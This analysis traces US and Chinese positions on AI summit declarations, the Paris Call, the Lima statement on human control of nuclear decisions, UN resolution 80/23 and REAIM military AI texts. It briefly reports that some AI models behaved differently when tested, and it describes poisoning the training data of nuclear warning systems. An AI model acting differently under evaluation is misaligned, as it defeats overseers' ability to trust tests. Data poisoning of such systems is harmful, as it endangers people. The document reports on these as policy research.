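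The suspicion is reasonable, because vagueness is an odd reason to refuse a declaration. A government that wants more on security can usually sign and then say so. PYMNTS quotes a British government source with a somewhat different complaint, that it contained specific language Britain could not amend. Britain may have had real objections that it would have overlooked if the US had signed.

Neither Britain nor the United States signed the declaration, but their reasons seem to have differed. Britain officially wanted more about national security, while the US reportedly wanted less about inclusion and the environment. Adding the security passages Britain had asked for would not have addressed the reported US objections.

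### What China gained

China took the Paris summit more seriously than the one at Bletchley, at least in terms of protocol. It had sent a vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, to Bletchley, but it sent Zhang Guoqing, a vice premier and Politburo member, to Paris as President Xi Jinping's special representative. Zhang posed with the heads of state and government for the group photograph in Paris, while Wu had been missing from the one at Bletchley.

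China's relationship with France partly explains why it signed. In a joint statement issued during Xi's visit to France in May 2024, China expressed willingness to attend the French summit, according to Geopolitechs' *China's Vice Premier ZHANG Guoqing will attend Paris AI Action Summit*. According to Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025), Macron thanked Xi for sending Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing as his envoy and told Zhang that France upheld its "strategic autonomy", which broadly means its freedom to act independently of Washington. Refusing to sign the host's declaration would have undone some of that goodwill.

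The text also suited Beijing. A few days before the summit, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said China aimed to advance the Global Digital Compact and encourage countries to attend the 2025 World AI Conference in China. In the statement, the supporters reaffirmed commitments from the compact and listed the conference among the "next AI milestones". Wu had called for open-source AI at Bletchley, but the governments left it out of their declaration there. In Paris, they made "open AI models" part of one of their three main principles, on the condition that such models comply with each country's own rules. This was well timed for China, because the start-up DeepSeek had just attracted worldwide attention with a cheap and capable open model.

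Zhang spoke in general terms, saying that China was willing to work with others to promote development, "safeguard security" and share its achievements in AI. He also promoted Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was sharper in Beijing on 12 February, the day after the summit. He said that China supported inclusive AI and opposed the "politicization of trade and technology under the pretext of national security". That sounds like a complaint about US chip restrictions, although Guo did not name the United States.

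The American refusal also benefited China. China Daily contrasted Vance's promise of American dominance with Zhang's offer to share AI, which would have been harder if both countries had signed. Chinese officials may have anticipated this opportunity, since reports of American doubts were public before the summit. But China had promised to attend nine months earlier, so it can't have gone to Paris just to embarrass the Trump administration.

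China gave up almost nothing by signing. Human rights law and gender equality, which might seem awkward for Beijing, appear in the declaration only as subjects for a global reflection. No government promised to test its companies' models or to agree with others on what makes a model dangerous.

China's decision to sign in Paris helps somewhat to explain why it did not sign the ministerial statement in Seoul. The two most likely obstacles in Seoul were the threshold plans and China's exclusion from the leaders' session. Neither was present in Paris, and China signed. Because both disappeared at once, it is impossible to tell which mattered more.

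The clearest Chinese remarks about dangerous AI came at a side event on 10 February, not in the official delegation's speech. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, said China paid close attention to international discussions about the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. She said that if countries used advanced AI against each other, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand". Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025) also reports that she described a new Chinese AI Safety and Development Network, set up with government support, as equivalent to other countries' AI safety institutes. Her remarks are better evidence of Chinese concern than the signature is, but she did not speak for the government.

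### Did the United States refuse AI safety?

Safety researchers criticised the statement before anyone refused to sign it. Herbie Bradley, who had worked at the UK AI Safety Institute, said in Transformer that the leaked draft contained "effectively nothing except for platitudes" and nothing concrete on research or government testing. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI called it "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, a US organisation that warns of extinction risk from AI, complained in Hürriyet Daily News' *World leaders seek elusive AI common ground at Paris summit* that the draft did not mention such risks. All of these criticisms also apply to the final version.

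The omission seems to have been deliberate, or at least unsurprising. Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had recently dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". One critic, Nick Moës of the policy non-profit The Future Society, called the energy observatory an "important step forward" but wanted stronger international action against systemic risks.

After the summit, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called it a "missed opportunity". The Future of Life Institute had urged countries not to sign the declaration because it considered the text vague and unambitious. A government could therefore have refused to sign on the advice of people who feared AI catastrophe.

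Semafor's headline, *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025), is misleading. The Paris declaration covered access, sustainability and cooperation, with one short paragraph on safety. By signing, the United States would have endorsed praise for the Bletchley and Seoul summits, but it would not have committed to testing a model or limiting a dangerous capability. There is also no evidence that it refused because of the safety paragraph.

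The headline describes Vance's speech more fairly. He began by saying he had not come "to talk about AI safety", which *Vance in First Foreign Speech Tells Europe That U.S. Will Dominate A.I* (2025) presents as a deliberate break with Bletchley and his predecessor, Kamala Harris. He mocked "hand-wringing about safety" and suspected that large companies asked for safety rules to keep out competitors.

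Vance added near the end of his speech that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window". He also compared AI to a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, a French hero of the American Revolution, because both could be valuable in the right hands and dangerous in the wrong ones. He was evidently thinking about misuse by hostile governments, and he did not discuss the possibility of people losing control of AI.

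## What did the two governments accept and decline around the AI summits of 2026?

In February 2026 both governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration, the first main AI summit declaration both had accepted since Bletchley Park. It does not mention risk. China supported the International AI Safety Report, a scientific survey of AI's dangers, but the United States declined to back it. Neither is listed among the signatories of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Macron launched in November 2026. The US Treasury secretary took part in the launch meeting, but there is no sign that France invited China.

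### What governments accepted in New Delhi

India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the successor to the Paris summit of 2025. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), from the Embassy of India in Belgrade, lists both China and the United States as supporters.

The number of supporters depends on the date of the list. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations when the declaration came out. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined in the following days, bringing the total to 91, according to Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The embassy's list has 89 names because it includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala.

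The declaration is dated 19 February, but Fortune (2026) reported that it came out late on Saturday 21 February, a day later than expected. An argument over wording probably did not cause the delay, because a revised draft dated 10 February, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), matches the final text apart from small corrections and blank spaces for the supporters' names.

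The supporters promised very little, even by the standards of earlier summits. They arranged the text under seven headings, or "chakras", such as science, workforce skills and access to AI resources, and under most of them they pointed to a project connected with the summit. For example, the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI is meant to widen access to basic AI resources, and the Trusted AI Commons is a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices. The governments mostly "take note" of these projects, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging them without approving them. They used the word "voluntary" ten times. Their closest thing to a promise is the closing statement that they "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations", which doesn't commit them to any specific action.

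The declaration does not use the words "safety" or "risk". Under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", the governments recognised the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that "enable innovation". They did not explain what AI systems should be secure against, so the passage could refer to hacking, misuse or something wider. They also wrote that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remained important, which is the closest the declaration comes to acknowledging that something could go wrong.

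| Subject | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier safety summits | Praise for Bletchley and Seoul | Not mentioned |
| Risks | AI's risks to information integrity | Not mentioned |
| UN work on AI governance | Support for a global dialogue and a scientific panel | Not mentioned |
| Inclusion and rights | "Inclusive" AI; human rights law and gender equality as subjects for reflection | None of these terms |
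| Energy | "Sustainable" AI; an observatory on energy impact | Energy-efficient AI systems |
| Openness | "Open AI models" | "Open-source AI applications", "where appropriate" |

Press summaries obscure some of these differences. The New Delhi declaration does not use the words "inclusive", "human-centric" or "sustainable", though Fortune wrote that it was built around "inclusive, human-centric AI development" and Free Press Journal described it as promoting inclusive and sustainable AI.

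### Why the United States accepted this text after refusing the last one

In New Delhi, the United States joined a list of endorsers that includes China, Russia, Iran and Cuba, which makes it less likely that it refused in Paris because it objected to signing alongside China. US officials may not have known every name in advance, but they could easily have guessed that China would sign again after signing in Paris.

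The reported objection to wording on inclusion and the environment is more plausible, because the later text dropped that wording. The supporters still acknowledged AI's growing demands on energy and natural resources, but they called for efficiency and described how affordable systems could spread AI and speed up local innovation. The United States could evidently accept the subject of energy in that form. However, the text also dropped the UN projects and the promise on information integrity, and either omission could explain US support instead. The United States may also have wanted to please India.

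In its account of this summit, the White House set out its "rejection of global governance", which is compatible with endorsing the declaration. The declaration does not contain the word "governance", and its supporters agreed to seek a shared understanding of AI "while respecting national sovereignty". The administration was apparently willing to join dozens of other governments in supporting a text as long as the text gave no international body a say over American AI.

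China is not known to have explained why it endorsed the text, but there was little in it for China to object to. The supporters wrote favourably about open-source AI and wanted AI resources to be cheaper and easier for all countries to obtain, and China has long advocated both.

Britain also endorsed the declaration, which is odd because it had found the Paris statement too weak on global governance and national security, and the New Delhi text mentions neither. Britain may have lowered its expectations of summit declarations, but its signature lends some support to the suspicion that it had followed Washington in declining to sign the Paris statement.

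### Who backed the International AI Safety Report

The governments in New Delhi also left out the International AI Safety Report, although its second edition came out on 3 February, in time for the summit. According to IISD, a Canadian policy institute, the report grew out of the Bletchley summit, Britain commissions it, and Britain's AI Security Institute houses its secretariat.

A government takes part by nominating one person to the report's advisory panel. Australia nominated Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026*. Bengio (2026) notes in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and does not endorse any particular policy. The independent experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its content, according to a summary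 by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026).

A government that participates in the report lends its name and an expert's time, and in return it can comment on drafts. It does not have to accept the findings, so it "backs" the report, as news reports put it, only in a weak sense. Some of the findings are alarming. The 2026 edition found that AI systems matched or beat experts on some tests relevant to developing biological weapons, and that some models behaved differently when they were being tested.

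The United States and China both took part in the first edition of the International AI Safety Report, in January 2025. For the second, the UN, the OECD, the EU and 29 countries, including China but not the United States, nominated panel members. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, confirmed in February 2026 that the United States had given feedback on earlier versions of the second edition but declined to sign the final one. This was a refusal, since the United States could have been named and had already contributed feedback.

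The Commerce Department, which was on the first edition's list, did not reply when a journalist asked why. The change of president is part of the explanation. The first edition came out days after Trump took office, so the Biden administration had made most of the American contribution. The second edition was the first one that Trump's officials could consider from the beginning. They may have disliked its content or been avoiding international projects in general. In January 2026 the United States had also left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement, which have little to do with AI.

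The US refusal is hard to explain as a way to avoid obligations, because the report contains no policy recommendations and being named on it would not have required the United States to do anything. Less than three weeks later, the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which also required almost nothing. One obvious difference is that the report is about danger and the declaration is not. This suggests that the administration did not want its name attached to warnings about AI, but a single case isn't enough to establish this, especially when the same government was leaving other international bodies.

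China's participation is mild evidence that Beijing takes the science seriously. China kept a nominee on the panel after the United States had left, but early access to the drafts would have been reason enough to stay, whatever Chinese officials thought of the risks.

### What the Paris Call of November 2026 promises

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is separate from the 2025 Paris statement and much more direct about danger. On 9 November, Macron hosted about 50 people, including heads of government, researchers and company executives, in Paris and by video. The signatories said they would pay particular attention to misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also named "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control", which is plainer than the wording on control at Bletchley.

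The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published in full by the Government of the Netherlands, commits governments, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format. Developers also committed to disclosing their models' capabilities and known risks, and to providing ways to shut models down, including during training and internal use. Governments committed to secure channels for whistleblowers, such as company employees, to report serious risks.

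Much of the rest is heavily qualified. Developers will support independent outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only if it is "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already allows some outside testing could reasonably conclude that it need not change anything. The signatories also promised "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", but each country's authorities would establish or recognise those standards, so they could differ between countries.

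In the passage on incident alerts, the signatories call rapid alert systems "essential" and commit to sharing information. On the details, they only "recognize the value" of promptly telling each other about serious cyber incidents and failures of control, and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help.

None of the promises has a deadline. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the signatories set no shared risk limits, and reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought the Call lacked effective enforcement.

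### Whether the United States and China refused the Paris Call

The signatory count in many reports, six countries and ten companies, was soon out of date. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and notes that the text "remains open to new endorsements". A day later, the Government of the Netherlands published a list that also had Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain, but only nine companies, because it no longer included the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

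The United States could probably have signed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the leaders of France and eight other countries at the meeting, according to a report by the news agency dpa in Al Bayan, *Macron pushes for tighter oversight of AI* (2026, in Arabic). The other eight countries were all on the Dutch list by 10 November, so the United States is the only national government known to have taken part without signing. It therefore declined the Call, but only mildly, because the text was still open and three of the other participants had also missed the first list. Washington is not known to have given a reason.

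The administration probably did not object to incident alerts as such. In September Bessent had proposed an alert system to Chinese officials, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, and the two governments then agreed to set up a direct incident channel. The plan for a common evaluation framework is a more plausible obstacle, given what the White House had said about global governance in February, but no official has confirmed this. The administration does not seem to have stopped American companies from signing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, while Google and Meta did not.

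China probably did not join the Call. The participants named in Al Bayan include no Chinese official, and Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) had described the guests beforehand as practitioners, researchers and people from industry. The EU had no official representative at the meeting either, despite its role in regulating AI, so China's absence may reflect only how Macron chose his guests. Without evidence that China was invited, its absence does not show that it refused, although Beijing could presumably have asked to join afterwards.

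## What did Biden and Xi say about AI and nuclear weapons, and does it still hold?

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement probably still holds, since neither government is known to have withdrawn it and neither has an obvious reason to let AI launch its missiles. But it covers only that decision, and a year later both governments declined to support a UN resolution that would have extended human control to the whole process leading up to it. In November 2026 they and Russia issued a declaration on nuclear risks that did not mention AI.

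### From Woodside to Lima

The United States had already promised in 2022, together with Britain and France, to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons. China made no matching statement until the Lima meeting, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, in November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. They agreed to have their officials hold talks on AI, but made no public promise about nuclear weapons. The officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit, and each side published its own account. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about US restrictions on technology. Neither side announced an agreement, so it is hard to tell how much the talks contributed to the sentence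 the two leaders accepted six months later.

### What the two governments published

According to the White House readout of their Lima meeting, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to address AI's risks, improve safety and international cooperation, and "promote AI for good for all". They also affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". On military AI, they stressed the need to consider the risks carefully and to develop the technology "in a prudent and responsible manner".

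In the readout, American officials attributed the statements on AI to "the two leaders" each time, presenting them as shared views. On Taiwan, Russia and trade, they mostly reported what Biden had said or what worried him.

The nuclear sentence also appears in the Chinese readout, so both governments reported the agreement. The UN has since treated it as a joint position. In resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the General Assembly took note of "the affirmation made by China and the United States of America" and urged other governments to make similar ones.

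The sentence on nuclear weapons does not mention AI, and only the surrounding sentences make clear that AI is the subject. The leaders "affirmed the need" for human control, which is a little weaker than promising to maintain it. NHPR reported that they "agreed" on the point, which is a fair summary of the politics, though American negotiators usually avoid the word "agreed" in such texts.

### Why they started with nuclear weapons

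Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the statement was an important first step for two nuclear powers in addressing a long-term strategic risk. The word "long-term" suggests that he did not think either government was about to let AI make launch decisions. Neither leader seemed to want that, so ruling it out was an easy place to begin.

The timing also helped. Biden had two months left in office and, according to NHPR, was trying to secure the progress he had made with Xi before Donald Trump took over. Xi had reason to appear cooperative, since he was telling Washington that China was ready to work with the next administration.

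At the same meeting, Xi criticised US export controls as "small yard, high fences", a reference to Washington's policy of tightly guarding a limited set of technologies. China accepted a statement on AI risk while its dispute with the US over chips continued, as it had at Bletchley.

China is not known to have explained why it accepted the sentence. It has long resisted formal nuclear talks with the United States on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). It likely accepted the Lima sentence because the sentence did not require it to limit its weapons, reveal how many it had or describe who could order their use.

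### Which steps the Lima statement covers

A decision to use nuclear weapons comes near the end of a chain of events supported by systems called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. These include sensors that watch for an attack, planning tools and the links that carry orders. RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, says their functions include situational awareness, planning, decision-making, force management and command execution.

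AI could help at every stage of detecting and responding to a possible nuclear attack. Suppose American satellites detect heat that might come from twenty missiles. Analysts have to work out whether the missiles are real, where they are going and who fired them. Staff then prepare possible responses, and the president chooses one or decides to wait. If the president orders a launch, the order goes to crews who check that it is genuine and carry it out.

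| Stage | What AI could do | Would this breach the Lima statement? |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Identify a possible launch in satellite or radar data | No |
| Analysis | Judge whether the attack is real and who is responsible | No |
| Options | Propose targets and rank possible responses | No |
| Decision | Advise the leader | No |
| Decision | Order the use of nuclear weapons without a human choosing it | Yes |
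| Transmission and launch | Relay the order, check it or operate equipment | Unclear |

The last row is unclear because "the decision to use nuclear weapons" could mean only the leader's choice, or could include the actions of the officers who carry it out. If a president orders a strike and an automated system carries it out, a human has controlled the decision in the narrow sense. The American, British and French pledge of 2022 avoids this problem by covering actions that inform a decision as well as those that execute it. Nobody outside the two governments seems to know whether they discussed that wider wording before Lima.

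Many specialists worry more about AI's influence on the earlier stages than about an automated launch. For example, a system might show the president a 95% chance of an incoming attack and six minutes to respond, and recommend one of three options. The president could refuse, but would have little time to question the evidence, the deadline or the choices, all of which the system had shaped. Both governments could build such a system and still keep to the Lima statement.

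RSIS describes several ways such a system could fail. Developers have few real nuclear crises to train it on, so it may perform well in simulations but badly in a real crisis. An enemy could tamper with the training data so that the system ignores a particular threat, and the damage might go unnoticed until a crisis. People under pressure may also trust a machine's recommendation too much because it looks more objective than a colleague's opinion.

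The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a July speech to Nobel laureates by the association's director, Daryl Kimball, raises the separate problem of speed. Kimball argued that AI's ability to process information quickly may look attractive to armed forces but could endanger human oversight of decisions and of the plans behind them. He also quoted the commander of US nuclear forces, who had said in March that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they helped it analyse and interpret "vast data streams". The commander did not say which data he meant, and much of the command's work has nothing to do with deciding whether to launch. Still, the United States is evidently using AI for analysis, which is one of the stages that the Lima statement leaves open.

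AI could make those stages safer, which weakens the case for keeping it out of them. People misread radar screens too, and a better warning system could prevent a false alarm from turning into a war. Braulio Fausto, a Mexican diplomat who works on disarmament, warned in November 2026 that AI could leave leaders with less time to calm a crisis. But he accepted that it could also process large amounts of data quickly and identify threats more accurately, according to *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026). There have been very few nuclear crises, so it is hard to train these systems or to test whether the gain in accuracy outweighs the loss of time.

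The Lima statement also does not define "human control". It does not specify how many people must take part, how long they should have or how much of the AI's reasoning they need to understand. Someone who approves a machine's recommendation in ten seconds without reading it is therefore arguably in control of the decision.

### Whether a promise without inspection is worth anything

Neither government can check whether the other is keeping to the Lima statement. RSIS notes that governments design nuclear command systems to be isolated and opaque, so outsiders would have great difficulty confirming what an AI system inside one does. Warhead numbers are easier to estimate, partly because satellites can photograph missile silos but not software. Outsiders estimate that China has more than 600 warheads and the United States more than 5,000.

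Inspections would not help much even if both governments allowed them, which is very unlikely. An inspector could confirm that a launch requires a human officer to turn a key, but not how often the officer would overrule the AI system. A programmer could also change the software the day after the visit.

A promise that nobody can verify may still be useful when both sides already want to keep it. Xi and Trump, like most leaders, presumably want to decide for themselves whether to use nuclear weapons. Each would gain little from secretly giving that decision to software, and would take an enormous risk. An American general who opposes automating part of a launch system can cite the Lima statement, and Chinese officials can raise it if they hear that the Americans are planning such automation.

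This defence works best for the narrow promise made in Lima. If the promise also covered warning and analysis, the temptation to cheat would be greater, because a military might fear that its rival was using AI to gain minutes. Verification would then be more important but no easier.

Four of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, voted against the UN General Assembly's resolution on AI and nuclear command. RSIS similarly infers that they wanted to guard against the expectations that even a non-binding text can create. That is plausible, because governments rarely oppose a text they consider meaningless, but the four powers also had other objections.

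### Why both governments declined the UN resolution

Mexico drafted resolution 80/23 for the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes it as the Assembly's first attempt to deal with AI in nuclear command systems. The committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions.

The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the nine governments that voted no as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no country with nuclear weapons voted in favour.

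The United States and China both declined to support a UN resolution that quotes their Lima statement with approval, but the resolution goes much further than that statement. In Lima, the two leaders wanted human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The resolution's supporters demanded "human control and oversight" over all nuclear command, control and communications systems, which would include early warning and analysis. They also urged nuclear powers to publish policies stating that their systems would "not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to explain voluntarily how they were carrying them out.

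| Text | What humans should control | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French pledge, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions | Endorsed | Outside |
| Lima readouts, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Nuclear command systems as a whole | Declined; voted no | Declined; abstained |
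| Shenzhen declaration, November 2026 | Not addressed | Endorsed | Endorsed |

The resolution's wider demand explains the American vote less well than the Chinese one, because the United States had promised in 2022 to keep humans involved in everything critical to informing and executing a nuclear decision, which is close to what the resolution demanded. Britain and France had made the same promise. The Assembly quoted the promise approvingly, naming only Britain and France, but both voted no.

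According to RSIS, the three governments said publicly that they could not support the resolution because its text did not reflect the potential benefits of AI for nuclear command systems. Its supporters mentioned benefits only for disarmament, such as using AI to help verify that a country has given up its weapons.

Some governments without nuclear weapons had a similar complaint, so it was probably more than an excuse. In the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Japan said it had abstained because AI's risks and opportunities need to be balanced. Switzerland voted yes but thought the text could have better highlighted how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, and it objected to wording that might imply that AI errors could directly cause nuclear incidents. Egypt supported the resolution but had the opposite complaint, that Mexico had given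 up much of its original ambition in search of agreement, only for the nuclear powers to "turn their back" anyway.

The Trump administration probably also disliked having the UN as the forum. When explaining its vote against a separate resolution on military AI in the same session, the United States said it would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It did not say this about the nuclear resolution, but the same objection would apply. If the forum was the main obstacle, the US vote on the nuclear resolution is weak evidence of whether Washington still wants humans to control nuclear weapons.

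China gave reasons similar to those of the Western nuclear powers, according to RSIS, but it abstained while they voted no. The difference may reflect diplomacy more than policy. China often presents itself as a friend of developing countries, many of which supported the resolution, and voting against Mexico's text would have put China on the same side as the United States. China may also have disliked the request to publish its nuclear policies in more detail. The American delegate complained in the same committee that China was building up its nuclear forces "rapidly and opaquely".

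Russia instead argued that it was premature to discuss the subject in the General Assembly before the nuclear powers had discussed it among themselves. Pakistan thought the text overlooked risks outside command systems and differences in how nuclear powers run those systems.

The resolution's supporters put the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's 2026 session, although no second vote is known. At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 members of a treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear powers to keep their weapons under human control and warned about adding AI to command systems. *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the conference. The United States and China were not party to the statement because they do not belong to the treaty. They stayed away because they reject a ban on nuclear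 weapons, so their absence is not evidence that they object to human control.

### What changed under Trump

A readout issued by one president does not bind the next, so the Lima statement could have lapsed in January 2025 without an announcement. Congress gave the idea somewhat firmer support in the annual defence act for 2025, which Biden signed a month after Lima. In it, lawmakers declared that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. That covers the launch stage, which the Lima statement leaves unclear. The act remains in place under any president unless Congress changes it.

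The best opportunity to renew the statement came on 19 November 2026, when Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin held an unprecedented three-way meeting in Shenzhen. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, had expired in February. Trump wanted a new agreement that would include China, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

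The leaders accepted a joint declaration instead of publishing separate accounts of the meeting. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) has four short points, on UN reform, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear weapons. Ulebor (2026) reported in *Trump, Putin, Xi agree to nuclear risk talks* that the White House also issued the declaration.

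In the declaration's point on nuclear weapons, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also said their countries would "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They did not mention AI or human control anywhere in the declaration. Renshaw and Hunnicutt add that the leaders gave no date for the dialogue and did not commit to reducing their arsenals.

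This omission does not show a retreat from Lima. The declaration is very short, and its nuclear point leaves out almost every other specific risk too. It also needed the support of Putin, who had not been part of the Lima statement and whose government had voted against the UN resolution. Moscow may have been less willing to accept a sentence that Washington and Beijing could agree on, or perhaps nobody proposed one.

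The promised dialogue could still take up AI. Russia had argued that the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves first, and three of them now plan to meet. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin’s nuclear moment* (2026), published the day before the summit, said that a commitment by the leaders and "clear directives" to start such talks would be a significant outcome. The leaders made the commitment, but without a date or an agenda, it is too early to tell whether they have given the directives. Kimball said that the meeting could at best begin a process leading to sustained talks on arsenals.

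Trump and Xi may have gone further in private. The day after they held a separate meeting in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both men had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*. Launching a nuclear weapon is a major military action, so this would cover the Lima promise and more. But Bessent gave the American account of the conversation, and he did not mention nuclear weapons in the remarks Faisal quotes. He also said humans should always be "involved" in military decisions, which could mean much less than controlling them.

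## How have the two governments treated declarations on military AI?

The REAIM summits on responsible military AI have produced three texts since 2023. The United States and China both endorsed the first, only the United States endorsed the second, and neither endorsed the third. A passage on nuclear weapons probably made the second text harder for China to accept, but it can't be the whole explanation, because China also declined the third, which has no such passage. In the UN General Assembly, China abstained in votes on autonomous weapons every year from 2023 to 2025, while the United States switched from yes to no.

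### What the REAIM texts would change for an army

All three REAIM texts are political promises without inspections or penalties, but they became more specific over time.

Under the Call to Action from The Hague, published by REAIM (2023), armed forces would keep people "responsible and accountable" for decisions to fire and teach officers enough about the software to know its limits. Its supporters warned that adopting AI too slowly could put armed forces at a disadvantage and that adopting it too early could cause accidental harm, so military leaders could cite the text to support either faster or more cautious adoption.

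The Blueprint for Action, which REAIM (2024) published after the Seoul summit, sets a higher standard. Under it, officers should be able to explain and trace the software's recommendations, and the army should have measures for human judgement and control over the use of force. But its supporters promised only further discussions on testing and oversight.

The third text, REAIM's Pathways to Action from A Coruña in Spain, resembles a checklist for buying and using military software. Before using the software in operations, Chile's army would carry out a legal review, test it for the specific job of recommending targets and train its officers. It would keep records for investigators to examine after a mistake, and the government might appoint a chief responsible AI officer. Much of this is still optional, since the supporters often "consider" or "encourage" a measure, or qualify it with "where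 appropriate".

| Text | Supporters | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | 57 countries | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| US Political Declaration, 2023 | 45 countries by November 2023 | Wrote it | Declined |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | 61 countries | Endorsed | Declined |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 45 countries | Declined | Declined |

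### Why the first text was easy to accept

The Netherlands, with South Korea, organised the first summit on military AI on 15 and 16 February 2023, almost nine months before the Bletchley summit. The Dutch government (2023) counted about 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups.

Reports differ on how many countries endorsed the Call to Action. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* gives 57, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. On the day of the endorsement, Sterling (2023), in *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*, reported more than 60, also including China. Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, wrote that about 60 nations "excluding China" had endorsed a text at the two earlier summits, but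 China was missing only from the Seoul endorsement.

Neither government is known to have explained its endorsement, but the text contained little to object to. Critics quoted by Sterling complained that it was not binding and did not address AI-guided drones, "slaughterbots" that could kill without human intervention, or the danger of AI escalating a war. The last complaint is slightly unfair, because the supporters listed "unintended escalation" among the world's concerns about military AI, though they proposed nothing specific to prevent it.

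According to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*, the United States put forward its own framework at the summit, while China recommended working through the UN.

### The American declaration that China did not join

The American framework was the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The United States presented it in The Hague and invited other states to endorse it. The South China Morning Post reported that 45 countries had joined by November 2023, when the United States and its partners began putting it into practice. They included Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not China.

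The declaration has ten measures, most of which a careful military would want anyway. It calls on armed forces to review AI weapons for legality, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train operators, test systems thoroughly, and be able to switch off any system that behaves in unintended ways.

China is not known to have given a reason for staying out of the US declaration. It more likely objected to who had written the text than to the measures themselves, which resemble the principles it had endorsed in The Hague. By joining, China would have accepted military principles drafted by the United States and endorsed mostly by American allies, just after arguing that the UN should be the forum. A February 2023 version also called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the United States dropped that passage before opening the final version for endorsement in November,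 so it does not explain why China stayed out after that.

### Did the nuclear passage keep China out of the Seoul Blueprint?

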